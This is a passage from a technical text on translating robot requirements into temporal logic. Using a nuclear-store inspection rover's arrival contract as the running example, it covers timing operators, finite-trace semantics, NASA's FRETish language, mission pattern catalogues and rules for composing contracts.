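The published contract uses the one symbol `at` both for the rover's location and for the completion of a journey. Two predicates can separate them. With p for the point (x, y):

∀p • at(p) ⇔ position(p)

∀p • arrived(p) ⇔ (goal = p ∧ at(p))

Here goal is the destination of the most recent move command, and an inspect command leaves it unchanged. The first line makes at(p) depend only on where Navigation locates the rover. The second makes arrived(p) true only when the rover is at p and p is where the Agent last sent it. If the second line used command = move(p) instead of goal = p, it would be equivalent to the published guarantee under a new name, and arrived(p) would become false as soon as the Agent ordered an inspection.

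A node that always answers yes now violates the first line. A rover crossing waypoint 9 on its way to 7 is at 9 but has not arrived there, so an Agent whose rules use `arrived` lets it drive on. Both predicates are true of waypoint 4 during its inspection and stay true afterwards, so the Agent's first guarantee applies and the rover moves on to 5. Using `arrived` requires storing the goal, which the current contract doesn't do.

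Luckcuck and colleagues came close to this distinction when they checked the Agent program. They translated being at waypoint i as two of the Agent's beliefs, that it was going to i and that the move had succeeded. Those beliefs describe an arrival, so a rover that someone had carried to waypoint i would not satisfy them.

### Questions for the author

None of these formulas can be called correct until the author of the requirement says what should happen in the cases the sentence leaves out. Fischbach and colleagues recommend asking, "Is the negative case of your conditional also valid?" For the arrival requirement one such question isn't enough. Its condition has two halves and can fail in three ways, and the author may well want different behaviour in each. A translator would need to ask at least the following:

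- If the rover is at (x, y) but nobody sent it there, should Navigation report that it is there? If it must, the published ⇔ is wrong. If it must not, `at` really means "arrived". If the author doesn't mind, the formula should permit both.
- May Navigation ever report a point where Localisation doesn't place the rover? If not, ⇒ is too weak by itself.
- Does the rover still count as having arrived while it inspects the waypoint? If so, the formula has to refer to the last destination and not to the current command.
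- Does crossing a waypoint on the way to another one count as being at it, and should the Agent react?
- Is this the only requirement under which Navigation may report a position, or could another one add a further condition, such as a sighting by a camera? Only in the first case can the translator safely treat the "if" as a complete list.

Fischbach and colleagues also advise writing the negative case into the requirement, for example with an "else". Here that could be a second sentence, such as "Otherwise, Navigation will not report that the Robot has arrived at (x, y)."

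## Adding time to the requirement

Under the arrival requirement, Navigation "will conclude" that the rover is at (x, y) if two conditions hold. "Will" could mean immediately, within a few seconds or at some later time, and the first-order guarantee does not specify which. Luckcuck and colleagues put an "eventually" in each contract, but it connects the assumption to the guarantee and does not appear inside the guarantee. In the English for the Radiation Sensor, waypoint i is "eventually" inspected, but the formula beside it has no temporal operator.

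An "eventually" outside the guarantee can't replace one inside it. Suppose command, position and at are values that change as the rover drives. Then ◊((command = move(x, y) ∧ position(x, y)) ⇔ at(x, y)) requires only that the two sides agree at some moment. A rover parked at the door before its mission already satisfies the formula, because both sides are false. The contracts avoid this problem by tying each output to a particular item of input, but a formula about a whole trace needs its "eventually" between the condition and the conclusion.

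### Four versions

To keep the formulas short, take one destination, waypoint 4, and let

- c mean that the command message now present is "move to waypoint 4",
- n mean that the message now present is a move command to somewhere else,
- p mean that Localisation places the rover at waypoint 4,
- a mean that Navigation concludes that the rover is at waypoint 4.

All four versions use the one-way arrow, since they differ only in when the conclusion is due.

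| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
| At once | G((c ∧ p) → a) |
| Eventually | G((c ∧ p) → F a) |
| Deadline | G((c ∧ p) → F[0,T] a) |
| Memory | G((p ∧ (¬n S c)) → a) |

As before, G means "always" and F means "eventually", which includes the present step. F[0,T] adds a deadline of T seconds. Someone has to choose T, just as someone had to choose the distance tolerance ε.

The memory version uses the past-time operator S, "since". The monitoring framework *Reelay* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which "A since B" is true now if B held at some point and A has held continuously from then until now. So ¬n S c is true if the Agent has sent the command to move to waypoint 4 and has not sent the rover anywhere else since.

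### Three traces

In each trace below, one row is one second, and the last row repeats for ever. The deadline T is 2 seconds.

In the first trace, Navigation reaches its conclusion a step late.

| Second | Command message | At 4 according to Localisation (p) | Navigation concludes it (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | move to 4 | no | no |
| 1 | move to 4 | no | no |
| 2 | move to 4 | yes | no |
| 3 | move to 4 | yes | yes |

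The trace violates the at-once version at second 2. It also violates the memory version, which requires an immediate conclusion too. It satisfies the other two versions. Most people who write this requirement would probably accept this behaviour, since a program needs some time to compute.

A compromise is G((c ∧ p) → X a), where X means "in the next step", but whether a trace satisfies it depends on the sampling rate. This trace satisfies it only because the recording has one state per second. At ten samples per second, the same rover with the same one-second delay would violate the formula.

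In the next trace, the Agent calls the rover back to the door, as it does when it learns of dangerous radiation. Navigation determines that the rover is at waypoint 4 only after the rover has left.

| Second | Command message | At 4 according to Localisation (p) | Navigation concludes it (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | move to 4 | no | no |
| 1 | move to 4 | yes | no |
| 2 | move to the door | no | no |
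| 3 | move to the door | no | no |
| 4 | move to the door | no | yes |

The eventually version accepts this trace. Worse, it would have rejected the trace if Navigation had made no report. If the node does not report at second 1 and the rover never returns to waypoint 4, only a false report can satisfy the formula. The deadline version rejects the trace because the conclusion was due by second 3, but it would have accepted the trace with T = 3. A deadline therefore rules out stale reports only if it is shorter than the rover's stay. A more direct remedy is to add the converse from the previous section in temporal form, G(a → p), which forbids Navigation from concluding that the rover is at waypoint 4 when Localisation places it elsewhere.

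In the last trace, the Agent sends its command once. The message is gone by the time the rover arrives, and Navigation never derives the conclusion.

| Second | Command message | At 4 according to Localisation (p) | Navigation concludes it (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | move to 4 | no | no |
| 1 | none | no | no |
| 2 | none | no | no |
| 3 | none | yes | no |

The requirement was meant to exclude this failure, in which the Agent told the rover to go to waypoint 4, the rover went there, and Navigation did not detect that it had arrived. But c and p are never true in the same row, so three of the four versions of the requirement are vacuously true.

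| Version | Late conclusion | Rover already gone | Command message gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | violated | violated | vacuously true |
| Eventually | satisfied | satisfied | vacuously true |
| Deadline (2 s) | satisfied | violated | vacuously true |
| Memory | violated | violated | violated |
| Memory with deadline | satisfied | violated | violated |

The last row combines two of the versions: G((p ∧ (¬n S c)) → F[0,2] a). Of the five formulas, it is the closest to what the author presumably meant, because it accepts the harmless delay and rejects both failures. It also departs the most from the English wording, because it adds both memory and a deadline.

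### A command as a message and as a memory

The trace with the missing command depends on how "is told to move" is interpreted. In ROS a message is an event, so a program that will need its contents later has to store them. The contract's condition, command = move(x, y), treats the command as a state that holds until a new value replaces it. If the robot keeps publishing its latest command along with its position, the last trace can't occur. But if it publishes each command only once, the guarantee stops applying as soon as the rover sets off.

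The memory version works in both cases, and a monitor can compute it with one stored bit. At each step, "told" is true if c is true now, or if "told" was true a step ago and n is false now. This bit serves the same purpose as the variable `goal`, which stores the destination of the most recent move command in the repair suggested earlier for the two-way guarantee.

The choice of n matters as much as the choice of operator. If n included every new command, an order to inspect waypoint 4 would cancel the record that the Agent had sent the rover there. Navigation would then not have to conclude anything during the inspection, even with the rover at the waypoint. If n includes only moves elsewhere, the record lasts through the inspection, but it may also last too long after a failed drive. The Agent's only commands are "move" and "inspect", so it can't tell the rover to stop, and its program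 only logs the failure. If a technician carried the stranded rover to waypoint 4 the next morning, the formula would require Navigation to treat this as an arrival.

A time bound can make the command expire. The formula ¬n S[0,600] c is true only if the command came within the last ten minutes. *TEMPORA* (2025) describes a method for verifying such formulas that handles the upper bound with a single clock, which measures the time since c last occurred. *RTAMT* (2025), a monitoring tool for robots and other physical systems, recommends past operators for monitoring in general, because a monitor can evaluate them from the values it already has, whereas it may have to wait for later values to evaluate a formula with F.

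### The same instant or a later one

Whether the rover's contracts are compatible with each other also depends on time. In the published contracts, `command`, `position` and `at` are all fields of one ROS message type, called `Snapshot`. Suppose one `Snapshot` records the rover's arrival at waypoint 4, which the rover hasn't inspected yet. The `command` field contains "move to 4", and the `position` field contains the waypoint's coordinates.

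1. By Navigation's guarantee, `at` is true of waypoint 4.
2. By the Agent's second guarantee, if the rover is at a waypoint it has not inspected, the command is to inspect it. So the command is inspect(4).
3. But the command is "move to 4", and the field holds only one command.

Any Snapshot of the rover arriving at an uninspected waypoint therefore breaks one of the two guarantees. Replacing Navigation's ⇔ with ⇒ doesn't help, because the derivation uses only the implication from the command and position to the conclusion. The guarantees are compatible while the rover is between waypoints, so a test in which it never arrives at one would not reveal the conflict.

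The conflict disappears if the Agent's command comes in a later message:

| Snapshot | Command | Position | Navigation concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move to 4 | at 4 | at 4 |
| 2 | inspect 4 | at 4 | nothing |

Navigation's guarantee holds within each row. The Agent's guarantee now connects the conclusion in the first row to the command in the second, which in temporal logic is

G((at(4) ∧ ¬inspected(4)) → X (command = inspect(4)))

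or the same with F in place of X. (Navigation concludes nothing in the second row because the published ⇔ forbids a report unless the command is a move.)

An engineer would surely intend the command to come after the report, since the Agent must receive a report before reacting to it. The contracts label each variable as an input or an output, which suggests this order, but the first-order formula has no symbol for it. Luckcuck and colleagues ended up with both readings. The monitor generated for the Agent tests each Snapshot by itself, while the LTL properties for the model checker allow the command to come at any later time. The same run could therefore satisfy the property checked at design time and still set off the monitor.

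As future work, they propose a notation for specifying that an input triggers an output, and possibly for real-time constraints. Mallozzi, Nuzzo and colleagues instead put time into the contracts from the start. In *CROME*, a framework for specifying robot missions, they write both assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic.

### "And" in a mission

A requirement can leave out time even when it contains no "if" or "will conclude". *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue of reusable mission formulas, gives the example "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office". Here "and" could allow the visits in any order, or it could mean "and then". Let k mean that the robot is in the kitchen and o that it is in the office.

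F k ∧ F o requires the robot to visit both the kitchen and the office, in any order. F(k ∧ F o) requires it to be in the kitchen at some point and in the office then or later. This second formula still lets the robot enter the office first, provided that it goes back, but an expert who had been told that the order mattered might well write it and stop there. To rule out entering the office first, Menghi and colleagues add ¬o U k, which means "not in the office until in the kitchen".

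| Route | F k ∧ F o | F(k ∧ F o) | F(k ∧ F o) ∧ (¬o U k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, office | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Office, kitchen | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Office, kitchen, office | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

Whether the detour through the office matters depends on why the kitchen has to come first. If the robot has to fetch a cup from the kitchen and deliver it to the office, visiting the office earlier does no harm. If it has to disinfect its wheels in the kitchen first, the detour takes it into the office before they are clean.

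The rover's requirements contain the same gap. REQ1 requires the robot to inspect every waypoint, in no particular order. This corresponds to F k ∧ F o, with twelve places instead of two. The Agent's first guarantee requires the rover to go from waypoint i to waypoint i + 1, which fixes the order. That is a sensible design decision, but a program that visited the nearest waypoint first would break the contract while still meeting the requirement.

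### Strong and weak "until"

The operator U in the kitchen formula is called the strong until because A U B is true only if B eventually happens. The weak until, written W, does not require B to happen, so A W B is true if either A U B is true or A holds forever. Replacing U with W would not change the meaning of the kitchen formula, because F(k ∧ F o) already requires a visit to the kitchen.

The choice between the weak and strong versions often matters. Take the requirement "The rover takes no reading for waypoint 8 until it has arrived there", and suppose the reading at waypoint 7 is red. The rover abandons the mission and returns to the door, as REQ3 requires, so it never arrives at waypoint 8 or takes a reading for it. This behaviour satisfies the weak version but violates the strong one, which also requires the rover to arrive at waypoint 8.

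The requirement "After a red reading, the rover keeps driving until it is at the door" needs the strong version, because the weak version would allow the rover to circle the store forever without reaching the door.

A translator therefore has to ask whether the robot must bring about the event after "until" or whether the event only marks the end of a restriction. Even if the translator gets this right, people who read the formula may get it wrong. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers whether given traces satisfied given formulas. The most common misconception was reading the strong until as the weak one.

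### When the recording stops

The traces in this section are infinite because their last rows repeat. A recording from a real rover ends, so "eventually" is hard to judge. Suppose the log of the late conclusion ends at second 2, when the rover has arrived but Navigation hasn't yet concluded anything. The log doesn't refute F a, because the conclusion may still come later, and the same would be true of a year-long log with no conclusion.

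Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, work out which verdicts a finite recording can support. It gives a final verdict only if every possible continuation would give the same one. By that test:

- F a can be confirmed, as soon as a happens, but never refuted.
- The at-once version can be refuted, by one step with c and p but without a. It can't normally be confirmed, because the rover might still fail tomorrow.
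- The deadline version can also be refuted, once T seconds have passed without the conclusion.
- The eventually version, G((c ∧ p) → F a), can be neither confirmed nor refuted. However the recording went, Navigation might still draw every conclusion it owes, or fail to draw the next one.

Amjad and colleagues discuss the last case in the form "every request is eventually acknowledged", and conclude that "no run-time monitor will ever be useful for this property". A monitor can therefore never detect when the rover violates what looks like the most natural translation of "will conclude". Adding a deadline, even one as long as an hour, makes the requirement checkable.

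If the recording is complete, however, for instance because someone switched the rover off after its mission, engineers can use a finite-trace version of LTL, in which "eventually" means "before the end of the trace". *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) adopts this logic for systems whose runs are finite, and *AgentLTL* (2026) defines F the same way to check the logs of AI agents that use software tools. If the log of a finished mission ends without the conclusion, the eventually version is false.

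The same definition produces false alarms when a log is cut off early. If the log of the late conclusion stopped at second 2, it would count as a violation, although Navigation reached the right conclusion one second later. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) therefore uses a "weak eventually", which allows the event to happen after the trace ends. This removes the false alarm, but a node that would never have drawn the conclusion also passes.

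"Next" also has to be defined for the last state of a finite trace, which has no next state. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, distinguishes a strong next, which is false at the end of the trace, from a weak next, which is true there. If the recording stops at the step in which the rover arrives, G((c ∧ p) → X a) is false with the strong next and true with the weak one. Before comparing verdicts from two tools, an engineer needs to know which definition each tool uses and whether the log covers the whole mission.

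## Structured English and pattern catalogues

The arrival requirement leaves open whether "if" also means "only if", and how soon "will conclude" means. Some engineers avoid such gaps by writing in a restricted English, where every sentence follows a template and every keyword has one defined meaning. A program then translates each sentence into temporal logic. Engineers therefore have to settle these questions in the English, before the program produces a formula.

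NASA's FRETish is a language of this kind. It is the input language of FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which is free and open source.

### The fields of a FRETish sentence

A FRETish requirement has up to six fields in a fixed order, as Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues explain in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are required.

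| Field | What it settles | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The part of the run in which the requirement applies | The whole run (default); in, not in, before or after a mode; only in, only before or only after a mode |
| Condition | What calls for the response | None (default); a condition that becomes true; a condition that stays true |
| Component | The part of the system responsible | Any name |
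| Shall | That the sentence is a requirement | "shall" |
| Timing | When the response is due | Eventually (default), immediately, at the next timepoint, always, never, within, for, after, until, before |
| Response | What must be true | "satisfy", followed by an expression that is true or false |

Newer versions have a further field for probabilities.

A condition in FRETish can begin with "upon", "if", "when" or "where". *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, a NASA tutorial by Mavridou, treats the four words as interchangeable. Each introduces a trigger, the moment when the condition turns from false to true, or the start of the scope if the condition is already true then. "If" never means "only if", so an author who wants the converse has to write it explicitly.

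The component has no effect on the formula, although it looks like the most important word in the sentence. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) omits the component from its definition of what a requirement means. Changing "Navigation shall" to "Agent shall" would therefore leave the formula the same.

FRETish also has no quantifiers. The rover's arrival guarantee begins with "for all x, y", so an author would have to write one FRETish requirement for each waypoint.

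### Becoming true and staying true

For waypoint 4, let `move_to_4` mean that the command message now present sends the rover there, `localised_at_4` that Localisation places it there, and `concluded_at_4` that Navigation concludes it is there. The arrival requirement then has at least two FRETish versions:

- `Upon move_to_4 & localised_at_4 Navigation shall immediately satisfy concluded_at_4`
- `Whenever move_to_4 & localised_at_4 Navigation shall immediately satisfy concluded_at_4`

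FRET can produce formulas that look forward in time or back. The backward-looking ones use two operators that have not come up so far. Y p, "previously p", is true if there was a previous step and p held in it. H p, "historically p", is true if p has held at every step up to now. Write q for the whole condition and a for the response. Conrad and colleagues' rules build the "upon" formula in three steps:

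1. The condition field gives the trigger, (q ∧ Y ¬q) ∨ (q ∧ first), where "first" is true only at the first step of the trace. This simplifies to q ∧ ¬Y q: the condition is true now and was not true a step ago.
2. The timing "immediately" makes the response due at the trigger itself, which gives (q ∧ ¬Y q) → a.
3. The scope is empty, so this must hold from the first step to the last. The result is equivalent to H((q ∧ ¬Y q) → a).

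"Whenever" is a more recent addition to the language. Mavridou's 2024 talk *Let's speak FRETish* translates a probabilistic requirement that begins "Whenever error" into a formula of the form G(error ⇒ …). On the same pattern, the arrival requirement becomes H(q → a). Writing that Navigation shall always satisfy `if move_to_4 & localised_at_4 then concluded_at_4` gives the same formula without "whenever".

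The two versions disagree about a Navigation node that reports its arrival once and then stops reporting it.

| Second | Told to go to 4 and localised there (q) | Concludes it is at 4 (a) | "Upon" | "Whenever" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | nothing due | nothing due |
| 1 | yes | yes | satisfied | satisfied |
| 2 | yes | no | nothing due | violated |
| 3 | yes | no | nothing due | violated |

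If the Agent acts on the first report it gets, "upon" describes the intended behaviour, because one report is enough. If the Agent might miss a message, "whenever" is safer. A jittery position estimate complicates the choice, because it can leave the waypoint and come back, and "upon" requires a new conclusion at each return.

Neither version solves every problem from the previous section. Both treat the harmless one-second delay as a violation, though an author can fix this by replacing "immediately" with "within 2 seconds". Both also require nothing if the command message has gone by the time the rover arrives. FRETish has expressions such as `occurred(n, p)`, for something that happened in the recent past, which could be used to check for an earlier command.

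The published two-way guarantee can also be written in structured English. `Navigation shall always satisfy concluded_at_4 <=> (move_to_4 & localised_at_4)` gives H(a ⇔ q). Someone who means only "if" is unlikely to write `<=>` by accident, which is an advantage over ordinary English.

### Keywords that mean more or less than they seem to

Suppose an engineer copies the English almost word for word: `If move_to_4 & localised_at_4 Navigation shall satisfy concluded_at_4`. Like the English, this sentence doesn't specify timing, and FRET interprets the empty timing field as "eventually".

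The default also gives an odd result for a log that stops in the second when the rover arrives, with no conclusion yet. Under Conrad and colleagues' finite-trace definitions, this log violates "eventually". It satisfies "within 2 seconds", which is supposed to be the stricter requirement, because it ends before the deadline.

"Always" can also cover more time than readers expect. Mavridou's tutorial pairs the English sentence "The altitude hold autopilot shall maintain altitude whenever altitude hold is selected" with the FRETish `if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude`. With a trigger and no scope, "always" applies from the first trigger to the end of the run, so the autopilot must keep maintaining altitude even after the pilot deselects altitude hold. A similar example in Mavridou's 2024 talk avoids this by putting the "if" inside the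 response: the autopilot shall always satisfy `if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude`.

*Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (Etumi, Taylor and Farrell, 2025) points out that "until" is weak in FRETish. The rover's drive to the door after a red reading needs a strong "until", which requires that the rover arrives, so `upon red_reading Rover shall until at_door satisfy driving` is not enough. Whoever writes the requirement has to add another, that upon a red reading the rover shall eventually satisfy `at_door`.

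### Explanations, a simulator and a proof

To help users notice such surprises, FRET displays, among other aids, an English description of each requirement and a diagram along a time axis. Giannakopoulou and colleagues show such a diagram for an autopilot requirement that applies only in "roll hold" mode. A grey box marks the time spent in that mode, and a green band inside it marks where the response must hold. For the altitude example, a green band stretching to the end of the run should make an attentive reader suspicious.

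FRET also has a simulator, which draws each variable as a line that is high when the variable is true and low when it is false. The user can change the values step by step, and after each change FRET runs the model checker NuSMV to check whether the requirement holds. For the four-second trace above, the simulator would show the "upon" version still true at second 2 and the "whenever" version false.

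The tutorial has a worked example in which a user rewrites a requirement twice. In English, the requirement is that if an aircraft's roll angle is over 30 degrees when the autopilot's roll-hold mode engages, the autopilot must set its reference to 30. The first attempt again combines a trigger with "always", and a comment on the slide reads "Hmm, this is not what I mean". The second moves the "if" into the response. The final version uses the mode as the scope and "immediately" as the timing, so the requirement constrains the reference when the mode begins but not afterwards. All three are valid FRETish, and only someone who knew the purpose of the English requirement could choose between them.

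The aids are useful only if the formula has the meaning that FRETish assigns to the sentence. Conrad and colleagues used the theorem prover PVS to prove that it does. They defined the meaning of a FRETish requirement as a set of traces, without reference to FRET's formulas, and showed that a trace belongs to this set exactly when it satisfies the formula FRET generates.

Eight scopes, two kinds of condition and ten timings give 160 templates. The team proved the result for each timing on an arbitrary stretch of the trace, then showed that each scope picks out the right stretches. A new timing therefore needs only one new lemma, not a new proof for every combination. The team also ran 10,000 generated test cases to compare their definition of FRETish with the one already built into FRET.

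The work revealed two mistakes in an earlier published description of the algorithm. One formula did not cover the case where a mode is already active when the trace begins. FRET's code was correct in both cases, so the mistakes had caused no harm, but extensive testing had not found them.

The proof covers backward-looking formulas on finite traces, for requirements with a trigger or no condition, including the "upon" version of the arrival requirement. It also covers a sentence with "always" and an "if" in the response, but not the equivalent sentence with the keyword "whenever".

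### Twenty-two patterns for robot missions

A pattern catalogue offers whole formulas with blanks for places and events, so the author picks one and fills it in. Menghi and colleagues, whose kitchen and office formulas appeared in the previous section, built their catalogue from 245 ordinary-language requirements in the robotics literature. They reduced these to 22 patterns for moving between places, avoiding places or conditions, and reacting to events. Each entry gives a template in temporal logic and describes what the pattern is for, where others have used it, and how it relates to similar patterns.

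The names themselves bring out the choices. An author who wants a robot to go to several places finds Visit, Sequenced Visit and Ordered Visit next to each other, and has to ask whether the order matters. For the nuclear-store rover, some of the patterns would work out like this, with c, p and a standing for the command, the position estimate and the conclusion, as before:

| Requirement | Pattern | Formula |
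|---|---|---|
| Go to every waypoint | Visit | F at_1 ∧ F at_2 ∧ … ∧ F at_12 |
| Return to the door after a red reading | Delayed Reaction | G(red → F at_door) |
| Arrival, at once | Instantaneous Reaction | G((c ∧ p) → a) |
| Arrival, in the next step | Prompt Reaction | G((c ∧ p) → X a) |
| Arrival, at some point | Delayed Reaction | G((c ∧ p) → F a) |

Menghi and colleagues' tool can also join patterns into a mission, but joining the patterns for visiting and returning with "and" would make a correctly abandoned mission count as a failure. If the rover finds a red reading at waypoint 7, drives to the door and stays there, it satisfies the formula for returning but violates the one for visiting. The mission needs an "or", so that the rover either visits every waypoint or abandons the mission, which roughly matches REQ4. The visit pattern also covers only being at a waypoint, but the rover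 has to inspect it.

The team evaluated the catalogue on 441 mission requirements and 1,251 mission specifications. Five of the missions came from scenarios they defined with two makers of human-size robots. They also checked the patterns' correctness in simulators and on two types of real robot. The evaluation is good evidence that the patterns cover what roboticists ask for, but it doesn't measure how often an engineer using the catalogue picks the pattern that a requirement's author would have wanted.

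Later researchers wrote the patterns in FRETish and extended the catalogue. Etumi and colleagues tried the extended version, with 28 patterns, on 116 requirements for space robots gathered from 14 publications. Many of the requirements fitted an existing pattern. For others the team added five new patterns, including Keep-Out-Zone and Phases, which is for missions that pass through stages in order. A few requirements fitted none of the patterns. The English often omitted timing. A pattern makes such an omission obvious but can't fill it, so the team mostly inferred the timing from their understanding of the mission.

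### RoboWorld

RoboWorld, a controlled English from the RoboStar group at the University of York, describes the robot's surroundings, whereas FRETish and the mission patterns describe what the robot must do. Its sentences state assumptions about the arena, the objects in it and the robot's body, and connect the inputs and outputs of the control software to physical events. A RoboWorld document for the nuclear store might state that the floor is flat, that the tanks don't move, and that the software receives an arrival signal when the robot is less than 25 cm from its goal. A tool translates the sentences into a mathematical model that combines events with continuous movement, so engineers can verify the software together with its environment.

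The last example sentence would tie the arrival signal to the rover's physical position, which the contracts leave out. It would still be an assumption, and if it is false, the proof doesn't apply to the real store.

### What happened in the case studies

In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) look back on four projects in which they used FRET. One involves an inspection rover that explores a grid map and must keep its battery charged. This is a different rover from the one in the nuclear store. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed.

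| System | Original requirements | FRETish requirements | What did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine controller | 14 | 42 | "For every sensor" |
| Mechanical lung ventilator | 142 | 121 | 21 left out, some because FRETish could not express them |
| Inspection rover | 28 | 28 | Quantifiers, in 7 requirements |
| Robot arm for grasping spent rocket stages | 20 | 20 | None reported |
| Dressing robot | 146 | 117 | None left out |

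The number of requirements rose for the engine and fell for the dressing robot. The engine team kept its 14 requirements in FRETish and added 28 more detailed ones under them. The dressing team split some requirements into parts, but more often found that two hazards had led to the same requirement in different words.

For the inspection rover's seven awkward requirements, the team used extra variables in place of the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". They restored the quantifiers by hand after FRET had exported the requirements to a language that supports them. In the engine project, they wrote `sensorValue(S)` and relied on readers to understand that S meant each of the four sensors, since the formula does not include that information.

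Mode changes were also hard to express in FRETish. A requirement's scope can restrict it to one mode, but the language has no built-in way to state that the system switches to another, so requirement writers have to track the current mode in a variable of their own.

Across these four projects, 66 of the 211 FRETish requirements use "eventually" or leave the timing out, which means the same thing. Some authors surely intended this, but it was probably unintended in the engine requirement that begins, "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, operating limit objectives shall be satisfied", and gives the speed limit of the engine's shaft as an example. Its first FRETish version had no timing, so a controller could satisfy the formula even if it let the shaft run too fast for an hour after a fault and then brought it within the limit only for an instant. The more detailed requirements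 use "until" instead.

The number of ambiguities is harder to establish than the number of requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues spent about 10 hours over 10 weeks clarifying requirements with an expert on the dressing robot, but did not record how many points they had to clear up. For the engine, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021), in *FRETting about Requirements*, report hour-long monthly meetings with their industrial partner over 10 months, and give examples:

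- "Sensor faults" turned out to mean a reading too far from its normal value, or no reading at all.
- "Tracking pilot commands" had a precise meaning, a change from one thrust setting to another, which had got lost in the drafting.
- The English introduced three control objectives with "e.g.", but they were the complete list.

Trying to fill in FRET's fields raised these questions, but the answers all came from the partner and the test cases. The partner described the benefit similarly, saying that the tool "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the requirements.

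One round of questions may not be enough. Sheridan, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Sharper Specs for Smarter Drones*, took the requirements for an autonomous tilt-rotor drone through four versions, adding new information each time. In the rocket-stage project, the team built monitors from the FRETish requirements, and running the system with them revealed further errors in the requirements themselves.

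### What the author still chooses

Someone also has to put numbers on vague words. In the dressing project, "timely" became 5 clock ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and detecting collisions "with a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9. The expert based these figures on experience of laboratory dressing experiments. A reviewer can at least see from the 0.9 that the robot may miss one potential collision in ten, and object to that.

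A well-formed sentence can also state a requirement that is impossible to meet. One of the detailed engine requirements is an example, although the industrial partner had checked them for errors. Its condition includes `observedThrust = V1`, the thrust before the pilot's change, and its response includes `observedThrust = V2`, the thrust after it, with the timing "until". By Conrad and colleagues' definition, an "until" response must already hold at the trigger. If a sensor goes dead while the thrust is V1 and the rest of the condition is true, the thrust has to equal V1 and V2 at the same instant. The rover's command and its arrival report conflict in the same way. The engine paper notes that the response is meant to update the variable and that this "is not obvious".

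Other mistakes are in the propositions, which the template does not constrain. SPHERES is a set of small free-flying satellites on the International Space Station that must stay inside a two-metre cube because they find their position from fixed beacons. Etumi and colleagues render this requirement as `Whenever moving SPHERES shall immediately satisfy x<2 & y<2 & z<2`. "Whenever" is a sensible choice, since the satellites have to stay inside the whole time they are moving. But the expression limits each coordinate on one side only, so if coordinates can be negative, a satellite at x = −50 satisfies it. A satellite that has drifted out of the cube and stopped also satisfies it, because the requirement applies only during movement.

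Realizability checking tests whether any system could meet the requirements. It could expose the contradiction about the engine's thrust, but it can't find the missing side of the cube, because leaving out a limit makes a formula easier to satisfy.

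## What happens to a contract when it is combined, model-checked and monitored

Luckcuck and colleagues combined the rover's contracts to derive a property of the whole system, checked each node against its own contract, and generated monitors to run alongside the rover. Each use needs the contract in a different form, so the team or one of its tools had to translate it again. Like the original translation from English, each later translation may change what the contract means.

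### Rules for connecting nodes

Write A₁ and G₁ for the assumption and guarantee of node 1, and so on. Node 1's contract is then A₁ ⇒ ◊G₁: if the assumption holds, the guarantee eventually holds. The rules for combining contracts depend on how the nodes are connected:

| Connection | What someone has to show | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: 1 feeds 2 | G₁ implies A₂ | A₁ ⇒ ◊G₂ |
| Branch: 1 feeds both 2 and 3 | G₁ implies A₂, and G₁ implies A₃ | A₁ ⇒ (◊G₂ ∧ ◊G₃) |
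| Join: 1 and 2 both feed 3 | G₁ ∧ G₂ implies A₃ | (A₁ ∧ A₂) ⇒ ◊G₃ |

In each case, the outputs of the earlier nodes must also match the inputs of the later ones. The rules extend to longer chains and to more branches or inputs.

Under the chain rule, if node 1's assumption holds, its guarantee eventually holds. That guarantee implies node 2's assumption, so node 2's guarantee eventually holds too. "Eventually, eventually" means the same as "eventually", so the conclusion needs only one ◊. If the contracts had deadlines, they would add up, so 2 seconds for one node and 1 second for the next would give 3 seconds for the pair. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a chain can never be too slow to satisfy its conclusion.

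The assumptions determine how much such a derivation establishes. Cardoso and colleagues introduced the chain rule in 2020 with the example of a rover whose Planner passes plans to an Agent. The Planner guarantees that its plans avoid obstacles, and the Agent assumes that they do before it picks the shortest. If the Planner's guarantee left out obstacles, the Agent's assumption would not follow from it, and the derivation would fail.

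Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that the rules have limits. People still apply them by hand. The rules are designed for nodes that take one item of input at a time and produce at most one item of output, so a burst of sensor data needs extra work, such as bundling several readings into one item. The rules also don't yet cover systems with an unspecified number of similar parts, such as swarms. The team reviewed 56 papers on verifying autonomous systems and judged the approach applicable to the case studies in 20 of them. Another 20 dealt with swarms or similar distributed systems.

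### Eventually both, or both at once

The join rule needs an extra assumption. Node 3 can rely on its input only when G₁ and G₂ hold together, but the contracts of nodes 1 and 2 promise only that each will hold at some time. Suppose Navigation's report is available only in second 1 and the Radiation Sensor's colour only in second 3:

| Second | Report available (p) | Colour available (q) | Both available |
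|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |

At second 0, ◊p and ◊q are both true, but ◊(p ∧ q) is false. The branch rule avoids this problem because its conclusion keeps the two ◊s separate.

Luckcuck and colleagues deal with it by assuming that a node's outputs persist. The report from second 1 is then still available in second 3, when the colour arrives, so ◊(p ∧ q) is true. They list removing this assumption as future work.

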